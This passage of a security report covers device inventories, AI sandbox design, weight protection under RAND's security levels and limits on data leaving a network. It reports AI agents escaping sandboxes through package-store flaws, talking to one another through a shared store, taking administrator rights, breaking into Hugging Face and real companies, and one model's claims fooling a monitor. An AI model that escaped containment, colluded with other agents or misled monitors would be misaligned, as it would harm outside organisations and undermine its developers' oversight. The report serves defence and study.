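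The directive covered anything with an ordinary network address, including phones, cameras and printers. It excluded software that an outside company hosts and manages, containers (packaged programs that may run for only minutes), and personal equipment that reaches a federal network only through a web page. An employer following these rules would not have listed the LastPass engineer's home computer, or a forgotten account like Microsoft's, because an account has no network address.

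CISA's directive exempted networks with a true physical air gap, but CISA warned that agencies often misapply the term. The directive covers any system that connects to the agency's operating environment through another system. This test is useful for any organisation that leaves an "isolated" network out of its inventory, because the omission would also hide any connections showing that the network isn't isolated.

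The voluntary August 2025 guidance for industrial plants recommends that owners combine a physical inspection with a network survey, because neither is enough alone in a plant full of old and specialised equipment. It also recommends updating the inventory whenever somebody adds or removes a device, even in an emergency. This is sensible because a technician who fits a spare modem to keep a plant running has little time for paperwork, and the modem may stay for years.

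CISA and its partners call the record of which network services each device offers "extremely time consuming to develop and maintain", and suggest starting with devices that communicate beyond the plant. An AI developer could similarly start with devices that can reach the weights or the internet, and leave the office printers until later.

### Refusing devices that cannot identify themselves

Some engineers would object that a complete inventory is unattainable. Virtual machines appear and vanish within the hour and employees bring in new devices, so the results of a search are out of date by the time it ends. These engineers would rather have the network refuse any device that cannot authenticate. An unlisted device then gets no connection, and the network's owner does not have to find it.

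The usual way to keep unapproved devices off a network is to give each approved device a certificate, a small file paired with a secret key that only that device holds. When someone plugs a device in, the network equipment checks that it has the key and blocks it if the check fails. This would probably have kept the Raspberry Pi off JPL's network, unless somebody had approved it or made an exception.

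Refusal has a further advantage if certificates expire. If each one lasts 90 days and the device's owner has to approve its renewal, a device whose owner leaves without being replaced loses its connection within three months. With an ordinary inventory, the forgotten device would stay connected until somebody noticed it.

The same idea works for assets that aren't hardware. By April 2025, Microsoft was automatically registering every new tenant in its security response system. It also required teams to create an inventory record whenever they created a pipeline (an automated process that builds and releases software), and it checked the record within 24 hours. This way, nobody has to search for the pipeline later.

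However, an owner who refuses unknown devices still needs an inventory. Many old controllers, sensors and printers cannot hold a certificate, so the owner has to admit them another way, often by a hardware address that another device can copy. The list of these exceptions is an inventory of the least trustworthy equipment on the network, and somebody has to keep it short and up to date. Turning on enforcement without knowing what is connected may cut off something important. To avoid this, owners commonly run the system first for some weeks in a mode that only records which devices it would have blocked, which also produces a fairly good inventory.

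Refusing unknown connections also checks only identity, not what the device or account does. The company laptops that attackers got into at LastPass and OpenAI were legitimate and would have passed. So would the old account at Microsoft, because the intruders had its password. The check also happens only at connections the organisation controls. An approved controller with its own mobile modem can open a route to the outside without using the plant's network.

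An inventory can be useful without being complete, though the objection is right that no large organisation will ever have a complete and current one. At JPL, a list good enough to make an unknown device stand out would have been a great improvement. Microsoft concluded from its own clean-up that periodic audits are not enough, and that security measures last only when staff check them continuously. That applies to certificates and exceptions as much as to lists of servers.

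Where an AI developer can, it should refuse unidentified devices by default and spend its inventory effort on what refusal cannot cover, mainly exceptions, permissions and outside connections. Keeping an inventory is also much easier in the part of the network that holds the weights than across the whole company, because engineers can build that part from a few kinds of machine and forbid everything else. If that part had 500 devices and the developer had listed 99 percent of them, five would be unlisted. Under the first illustration's assumptions, the chance of an opening would be 5 percent, and a team could realistically look for those five devices.

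## Sandboxes at AI developers

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that AI agents had reached the internet from sandboxes that should have been offline. OpenAI's agents broke out through a service the company had deliberately given them, while Anthropic's sandboxes had an open internet connection that nobody knew about. This happened even though a sandbox should be one of the easiest places to keep a complete inventory, because the developer's own engineers choose everything in it.

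### The parts of a sandbox

An agent's model and its sandbox usually run on different machines. The model runs on servers that hold its weights. When the model issues a command to edit a file or start a program, the sandbox carries it out and returns the result. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox therefore hasn't yet reached the weights, though it may have reached machines that offer a path to them.

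The innermost part of a sandbox is a container or a virtual machine. Programs in a container share the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that system may let them out. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which gives an intruder another layer to get through. Network rules around the container or virtual machine determine which addresses the sandbox can contact. Agents also need things from outside, such as software packages (ready-made components for building programs), which they get from services that many sandboxes share.

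OpenAI described its sandboxes in a technical report in August 2026. Each run had its own container, and network rules varied by task, so some agents could browse the web while others had no internet access. To supply packages, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. This was partly a security measure, because agents could install software from the store without contacting public websites. The store itself could go online to download packages (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

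This made the store part of the sandbox's boundary. Agents could send requests to the store, the store could send requests to the internet, and only the store's own software prevented an agent from reaching the internet through it. A rule that a sandbox may contact only the package store therefore fails if an agent can exploit that software. The same is true of any other service that a sandbox can use, such as a collection of saved web pages or a log collection system, if the service can reach places that the sandbox can't.

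A shared service also connects the sandboxes to one another. If 1,000 sandboxes use the same store, an agent that takes over the store may be able to pass messages or altered software to all of them, whereas an agent that breaks out of its own container and gets no further doesn't affect the other 999.

### The breakout at OpenAI

Agents at OpenAI were misusing the package store two months before they broke into another company. In May 2026, an agent in training needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that allowed them to write files, so they could leave notes without hacking the store. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw to make the store contact the internet for them.

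An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access around that time. But in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Warnings had also failed to reach the right people at Davis-Besse and LastPass.

On 26 June, agents took control of the store while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models were capable of. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an old login-renewal function, which OpenAI calls "legacy", to turn their shared login into an administrator's.

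The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept control of the store for another week, until their heavy use crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI then took the store offline and found the administrator-level break-in. It removed the shared login from new work, blocked the old function and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuilt store went into service early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet again through a different zero-day in the same store.

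On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet from there. OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection, so the agent went through the store instead.

Once online, the agents looked for answers to their test questions and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset. Whoever published the logins had probably forgotten them or never noticed them. Over the next three days, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. Neglected credentials therefore helped the agents on another company's network, not on their developer's.

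Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. An alert on 19 July about activity inside its own network led OpenAI to the connection. The company says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. That day, agents noticed that the machine hosting their sandbox was running a version of Linux with a recently published flaw, so they adapted a published exploit and took control of the machine.

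In a separate run on the same day, agents powered by another internal model found material for making administrator credentials in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there. The new agents used it to make themselves administrators again.

Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud environment, which may have exposed some internal research systems to internet traffic. The agents set up this uncounted connection themselves, whereas people had set up the ones in the earlier cases.

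OpenAI reported no theft of model weights.

### Old, unpatched, left behind or unknown

The weaknesses in this incident were of several kinds, and a better inventory would have helped with only some of them.

| Weakness | Kind | Would a better inventory have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The old login function in the package store (26 June) | Legacy, with a zero-day flaw | Perhaps. Staff might have switched the function off, but they had no patch to install. |
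| The flaw that reopened the internet (July) | Zero-day | Hardly. OpenAI knew about the store and had approved it. |
| The Linux flaw on the host (19 July) | Unpatched | Probably, if a fix was available. |
| The key material in the store (19 July) | Left behind | Only if somebody had searched the store's contents. |

The login function was old but does not quite fit the definition of a legacy device, because JFrog still supported the store and worked with OpenAI to test patches. Supported products often contain old functions that few customers use. An inventory that lists only products will miss these functions. Recording which functions are switched on helps staff turn off those they don't need.

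The host is the closest match to the unpatched machines in industrial plants. OpenAI does not say whether a fix was available or, if so, for how long. AI agents can exploit a published flaw so quickly that even a short delay in patching could have been enough.

The key material the agents left behind was a forgotten asset, but an inventory from the start of the month could not have included it, because they stole the store's signing key on 13 July. On 20 July responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Employees usually take years to leave behind that many unrecorded accounts, but the agents did it in weeks. A developer that runs such agents may need to search for new accounts and keys every day.

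The alert of 27 June does not belong in the table because the equipment worked. Staff received the warning, correctly identified the source and decided to let the run continue. This was perhaps OpenAI's best chance to prevent what followed. If the responders had stopped the run and examined the store, they might have found the agents' administrator access a day after it began. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

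The incident is evidence against the claim that forgotten devices are the main weak point in containment. OpenAI calls zero-days in the package store the agents' "principal egress path to the public internet". The store was a current product that OpenAI ran deliberately and any competent inventory would have listed, so a search for forgotten equipment would not have closed this path. OpenAI did close off the old login function, but the agents still got out within two days.

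The evidence better supports the modest conclusion that neglected components are one weak point among several. The agents used the old function to take control of the store, the Linux flaw to gain a host, and the leftover keys to regain the access they wanted. The store was also, in a sense, an uncounted connection. Its operators knew that it could reach the internet, but their rules did not account for agents directing it. The Polish heating plant's controller was the same kind of connection.

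### Environments that were online by mistake

Anthropic began checking its own tests of its Claude models after OpenAI disclosed the breakout. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

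The models had been attempting exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told them in the instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. Neither company knew about the connection until the review in July.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Four runs attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

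Anthropic's first review was incomplete. In September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The agent's search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, in another exercise by the same partner.

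Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude examined those further. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These failures happened because people were mistaken about which environments were connected. The agents at OpenAI needed zero-days to get out, but Claude used a connection that was already there. The connection belonged to environments in regular use, and none of this seems to have involved old or abandoned equipment.

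Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for traces of internet access because it had no correct list of which environments could reach the internet and when. With such a list, it could have gone straight to the affected runs. The first review also depended on knowing which runs might have been online, which Anthropic and its partner had got wrong.

A simple check would probably have caught the mistake. Before each test, a program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address and stop the test if it succeeds. But this check covers only the paths the program tries. At OpenAI, a direct attempt to reach the internet would have failed, and the engineers would have wrongly concluded that the sandbox was sealed. They would also have had to examine what each shared service could do for an agent.

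The false belief also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, because their instructions said they were offline. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

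Accurate instructions might therefore not have been enough. But Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI began on 20 July by cutting off outbound network access for agents' sandboxes and blocking their access to the package store, which it later removed from that environment. It also required every sandbox to run in a small virtual machine. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the family of models behind the intrusion had stopped, but six days later it found one more copy running.

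OpenAI's longer-term plan adds overlapping controls. Risky code must run in a virtual machine, with one set of network rules at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole group of machines. OpenAI is also trying to stop an agent that takes over a machine from rewriting the rules that confine it, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

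Two independent layers can contain an agent much better than one. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a gap that an agent could use, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000, provided the gaps were unrelated. But if both layers allow access to the same service, a single flaw in that service could get an agent past both and undo this advantage. Changes to the shared services therefore matter as much as the extra layer.

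Less than four weeks after OpenAI published this plan, another model escaped. On 20 September, an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The mechanism for shutting the model down also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). DNS is another shared service, and it is easy to overlook because almost every program that uses a network depends on it.

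OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing this kind of training. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. For a sandbox, the developer would have to explain how it knows that there is no path to the internet.

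Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that training had since resumed without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement, an offline store of web pages that models can consult. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new setup, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is better for OpenAI to find such gaps itself, but the results suggest that more remain.

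According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would deal with September's mechanical failure, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when nobody ordered a halt.

Anthropic asked every partner testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Hacking tests should have no internet access by default, and the sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model itself. The partner has to verify this before every evaluation. It should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run in real time. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than assure it that it has no access.

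Partners also have to confirm that each exercise is solvable. OpenAI's experience suggests that solvability affects containment. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cannot succeed by legitimate means seems more likely to start testing its surroundings.

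Developers run these tests thousands of times, so an escape that is rare in any single run becomes much more likely overall. If one run in 10,000 found a way out, the chance of at least one escape in 5,000 independent runs would be about 39 percent. If the agents share a message board, the first to escape can tell the others how.

Anthropic had started strengthening its systems in April, before any of this was known. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired old configurations and shared internal services, the components most like those that failed at OpenAI. But Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had secured its own systems while a contractor's environment stayed open, much as FirstEnergy's firewall did not cover its consultant's line. A later check of Anthropic's internal tests found sandbox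 misconfigurations that models had taken advantage of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

Both companies now rely more on monitoring as well. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. But when Anthropic tested a comparable monitor on its own incidents, the model's repeated statements in the Mythos 5 case that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

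### Air-gapped testing and its cost

Some outside experts want developers to go further and test their most capable models behind an air gap. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, said in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) that "you need true air gap so that these agents can't jump". Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that developers should "definitely" consider an air gap. Both work for companies that sell security services, and both spoke in July, a month before OpenAI published its technical report.

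The report largely supports the case for air gaps in the Hugging Face intrusion. Behind an air gap, the package store would have had no internet connection for the agents to exploit. The agents could still have used it as a message board and taken over other machines on the same side of the gap. An air gap would have helped Anthropic only if somebody had checked that it was in place, because Anthropic already believed that its environments were offline.

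The model and the sandbox exchange messages constantly, so an air gap around an AI agent must either enclose both or have a link across it. Anthropic's rules for partners allow such a link. A strict air gap would require the developer to place the model's weights inside the test facility, on the same isolated network as an agent instructed to break into computers. The developer would then have another copy of the weights to protect, and staff would have to bring in software by hand.

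Keeping a sandbox offline also makes tests less realistic. In some tests, developers want to know what a model does on the real internet. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 live internet access during one of its own tests, and reported in August that the model had taken unauthorised actions there. Testers can supply offline copies of web pages, but it is much harder to imitate strangers who answer messages or companies whose scanners install whatever they find.

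A model may also behave differently if it judges that its environment is simulated. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the results to predict how they would behave in the real world. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this loss of realism against the risks of internet access.

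Tests like ExploitGym probably lose little without internet access. Such a test measures whether a model can break a particular program, and engineers can copy that program into an isolated network. OpenAI's agents used the internet mainly to look for the answers, so their access made the test less accurate as well as more dangerous. Live access is easier to justify when a test examines how a model treats real people and systems. Even then, before testing an unreleased model, Anthropic now wants to establish with its partners whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

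## Protecting and tracking copies of model weights

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox, or a thief who gets in through a neglected device, still has to reach a copy of the weights to steal them. How hard this is depends on how many copies there are, who can reach them and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The developer controls all three factors, so it can make theft much harder even if it never finds every old device on its network.

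### RAND's five levels

The vocabulary of weight security comes mostly from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked for leading AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and matched each class with a Security Level that should stop it. The table lists some measures that concern copies and devices. Each level also includes the measures of all lower levels.

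| Level | Attackers it should stop | Copies of the weights | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypt them and log who opens them. | Update company devices within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep them on servers only. Prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. | Make every device on the network visible and trackable. Update staff devices within 7 days and production systems within 21. |
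| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Keep them in a few central places. Several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy. | Monitor the whole inventory constantly, down to printers and thermostats. Install critical fixes within 2 days on staff devices and 7 on production systems. |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Keep them on physically separate machines, with a hardware limit on outgoing data. | Ban phones, laptops and USB drives near those machines. |
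| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep them on a completely isolated network or in special tamper-proof hardware. | Inspect every device on the isolated network for tampering, for example weekly. |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

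The update deadlines are probably the most outdated. Allowing three weeks to update a production system may have been reasonable in 2024, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a machine in a day through a recently published Linux flaw. Even the seven-day deadline at SL3 is longer than the three days in CISA's latest directive to US agencies.

### Neglected devices among the 38 attack vectors

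RAND listed 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

Several ways of stealing model weights involve neglected equipment or careless habits. Attackers can exploit flaws that the owner has not patched, including flaws in products whose makers no longer issue patches. An old login method may still work alongside a stricter new one. Attackers can tamper with a work device at an employee's home or in a hotel room, or leave an infected drive where staff will find it. They can get malware across an air gap, usually on a USB drive. They can also look for a poorly guarded extra copy of the weights.

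The number of such vectors is a poor measure of their importance, because one theft usually combines several. RAND cites the LastPass breach under two headings, as an example of an unpatched flaw and of intruders using one foothold to steal more credentials.

When the experts rated the feasibility of each attack vector, they counted an attack as a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Control of a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. The same test is useful for the claim that one neglected device can be enough. A forgotten server whose account can still read the model storage would pass, but a forgotten printer on a guest network would not.

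Equipment that seems unrelated to data can also give attackers a way in. Attackers who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network. According to RAND, national security experts consider low-tech infrastructure in general full of such openings. Data centres need a lot of cooling equipment, and outside companies often maintain it.

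Many isolated American networks for secret and top secret information automatically test whether they can reach the internet, which they should never be able to do. One expert cited by RAND said that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on such networks.

The figure comes from one person, and it is unclear how many networks it covers. It would mean a lapse almost every day on a single network, but three a year on each of 100 networks. Many lapses may also have lasted only seconds. Still, the owners of these networks have strong reasons to prevent such connections and test for them continually. An organisation that never tests would have little basis for assuming it does better.

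### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND advised developers to gather all copies of their weights on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. It listed both among its urgent priorities and thought developers could achieve most of those within about a year.

The argument for centralising copies is that a thief needs only one and will choose the easiest to steal. In one of RAND's examples, attackers stole Uber's user data from database backups kept in a less secure environment. In another, from 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token covered more data than intended. The exposed data was equal in size to 19 copies of a two-terabyte model and could be reached without breaking in.

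Giving fewer people access also reduces the number of devices that matter. Each person brings at least one laptop, one or more accounts and a home network. A developer that cuts the list from 1,000 people to 100 has much less reason to worry about the other 900 people's equipment. The remaining equipment becomes a greater concern, because an attacker may then concentrate on a few individuals, as happened at LastPass.

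For SL3, RAND suggested limits for different kinds of access:

- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a system that restricts how much data comes out.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- At most 20 may make copies.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights more than about most things. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

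Part of the disagreement is resolved if people can use the weights without being able to copy them. RAND gives the example of a server that lets approved researchers run any code but limits each to one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. A dishonest researcher who used the whole allowance to steal a two-terabyte model would need 2,000 months, or about 167 years. All 50 working together would need more than three years.

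But many existing tools do not work this way. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights. Developers would have to rebuild those tools or move the researchers who need them onto an isolated network.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's description of SL5 sketched what a developer would need. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn it into a standard that companies can build to, and published version 0.1 in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with state support and a budget of up to $1 billion.

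RAND had pointed out that a company selling access to a model can hardly take it offline. Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid this problem by writing mainly for developers close to automating AI research. They expect such a developer to get more and more of a model's value from internal research, and a model used in-house can stay on an isolated network.

The design has two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network for developing, training and running models inside the company. It can include several buildings, joined by links that each pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

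The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain only the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only approved code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and researchers may not write and run code on the spot. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place in sandboxes on the outer network, so an agent that escaped its sandbox would still be outside the enclave.

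The rooms that house the network may not contain any wireless devices. Staff must connect all equipment by cable and remove or disable its wireless parts. This would rule out a controller with a built-in mobile modem, like the one at the Polish heating plant. But someone has to open or test each device to confirm that its wireless parts have been removed or disabled, and they can only check devices they know about.

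The draft does not require a list of those devices. Its configuration management section, where such a requirement would normally appear, contains only the rule on authorised software. Thiergart and colleagues deliberately limited the first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip features. They leave the rest to existing government baselines, mainly the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates the strictest FedRAMP requirements. The complete standard will therefore probably include the usual device inventory.

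This order of work is sensible because a company can start listing its devices this week but must construct a shielded building before using it. However, a developer that treated version 0.1 as a complete checklist could build an expensive enclave without recording which devices are connected to it. The draft requires an inventory of suppliers and requires AI chips in the enclaves to prove their identity before they connect, but it sets no such rule for the cooling controllers, cameras and network switches around them.

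### How fast the weights could leave

The draft's last line of defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Because the limit is part of the hardware, an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot raise it. Unlike an alarm, it works even when nobody has noticed the theft.

A two-terabyte model (a trillion weights at two bytes each) would take about 23 days to copy out at one megabyte a second. Over an ordinary gigabit link, which carries 125 megabytes a second, it would take about 4.4 hours.

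| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| None, on a gigabit link | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's limit for SL5) | 3 years and 4 months |
| 5 percent of the model's size a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years |

Compression shortens all these times. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would compress the weights to four bits each, a quarter of the size used here, and to leave a large margin beyond that.

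Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a speed, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants a theft to take. One megabyte a second is only an illustration, and it would probably be too fast. The intruders at Microsoft went unnoticed for about six weeks and the one at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for ten months, both longer than the 23 days needed to copy the model at that speed. At 50 gigabytes a month, an intruder who stayed for ten months would take a quarter of the model.

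The yearly limit at SL4 applies to network connections and still holds at SL5. SL5 adds a monthly limit that also counts drives and even paper documents that people carry out. For a model of this size, the monthly limit allows a total of 600 gigabytes a year, but network connections can still carry only 100.

A limit on how fast data can leave an enclave protects model weights only if it covers every connection. Suppose an enclave has one official link, limited to one megabyte a second, and a gigabit maintenance cable that a contractor installed and nobody recorded. An intruder who finds the cable can send the model out in an afternoon, despite the limit on the official link. Even if every connection is recorded, ten links limited to one megabyte a second each would together let an intruder send the model out in 2.3 days. RAND therefore applies its limit to the total across all connections,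 which a developer can calculate only if it knows them all.

Unrecorded connections are therefore a greater danger here than almost anywhere else in a developer's network. RAND's measures for SL4 include testing for them with a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to contact an address on the internet. A team of people separately looks for more creative ways to get data out. These tests can reveal a cable that nobody recorded, but they will probably miss a modem that somebody switches on once a month.

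A limit on outgoing data does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so it would get through almost any limit at once. If an encrypted copy of the weights already exists outside the developer's network, perhaps as a backup, a thief needs only the key from inside. The LastPass intruder was in much the same position, because the encrypted backup was in cloud storage and the key was elsewhere. The limit therefore protects the weights only if the developer also knows where all the copies are.

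RAND's experts had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal research, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Text takes up little data, so even a limited link can carry many answers from a model. The draft suggests saving capacity by summarising results inside the enclave or removing the long reasoning that models write before they answer.

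Training a single model at several sites is much harder. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model itself, and sending one that size would take 23 days at a megabyte a second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules, and raise the possibility of carrying updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives. Staff would then routinely take files as large as the model's weights out of the building, and the developer would have to track each drive as carefully as it tracks its cables.

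### Counting the copies

A developer rarely has just one copy of a model. During training, software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A 60-day training run that saved a checkpoint every six hours would produce 240 of them. If a clean-up program deleted nine out of ten, 24 would remain, and the last few would probably be almost as capable as the finished model. Other teams then make their own versions for testing, further training and everyday use.

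RAND treats extra copies of the weights as a separate attack vector. Some are deliberate, such as backups or a research team's working copy, but the security team may not know about them. Others are leftovers, such as old checkpoints or a copy that a researcher meant to keep for only a day. Like a forgotten device, a forgotten copy may sit outside every protection the developer has built. It is worse in that an intruder who finds it already has the weights, rather than just a device from which to look for them.

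The copy OpenAI found late, after the Hugging Face intrusion, was a checkpoint of this kind. Staff had reported by 23 July 2026 that they had locked down the weights of the whole model family. They then found one more checkpoint, still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, according to OpenAI.

This is probably the most direct public evidence that a leading AI developer can lose track of its models. The search was part of a company-wide response with regular reports to senior executives, so lack of effort does not explain the miss. But the case involves only one checkpoint, and OpenAI does not say whether the checkpoint was missing from company records or staff overlooked its entry. OpenAI also does not report that anyone stole or misused the checkpoint.

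Staff can look for a checkpoint that is in use by the traces its traffic leaves, but they have to search storage to find one that sits untouched. Because model files are so large, a search for big files should find most of them, unless somebody has split them up or moved them to storage that the search does not cover.

It is easier to record a copy when somebody makes it than later. The record could state which version it is, where it is stored, who approved it, which key encrypts it and when it should be deleted. A deletion date would deal with copies that a researcher needs for only a day. At SL3, RAND's recommendations would also prevent employees from making additional copies on their own, so every copy would require approval and therefore have a record.

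RAND also describes a trap for intruders. The developer puts a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to use. If somebody opens the file, the security team gets an alert. Many experts think such traps are ineffective. They would probably not catch a thief who already knows where the real copies are, but they might catch one who is searching for forgotten copies.

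### Making a stray copy useless

A developer can also guard against copies it has missed. If it encrypts every copy and holds the keys in one central system, it can re-encrypt the copies it knows about with new keys and destroy the old ones, which leaves any forgotten copy unreadable. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing their keys.

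Encrypting weights and destroying old keys appeals to an organisation that cannot find every copy, because it can control a few keys instead of searching thousands of discs. But this fails if a researcher has saved an unencrypted copy or someone has copied the old key, and it does not affect an intruder who already has a decrypted copy.

A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. *Confidential computing* is meant to protect them during this step by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip. If the key never leaves that part, a copy of the encrypted file is useless on any other machine. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that the technique would greatly improve weight security, but in 2024 they considered it immature.

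The protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that it relies partly on the computer's main processor, and that chipmakers do not promise their hardware will resist attackers who can physically handle it. They advise AI developers to start negotiating with manufacturers early, because new chip features take years to develop.

Security specialists appear to give hardware that protects weights a higher priority than better record-keeping. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the areas for progress that more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society consider most important. A national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. None of the top ten was about inventories of devices or copies.

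The ranking is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the claim that forgotten devices are the main weak point, because the leaders were choosing areas where the whole field needs progress. Inventories require persistent work inside each company but no invention or new policy, so they might be missing from such a list even if they mattered a great deal.

### What developers and regulators require

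RAND observed in 2024 that AI companies' voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, promised stronger security for more dangerous models but did not yet contain concrete plans to achieve it. RAND offered its security levels partly to help supply those plans. For instance, outsiders can better judge a company's promise to protect a model against criminal gangs if they can compare its measures with the list for SL3.

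In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act makes protecting the most powerful general-purpose models from theft a legal duty.

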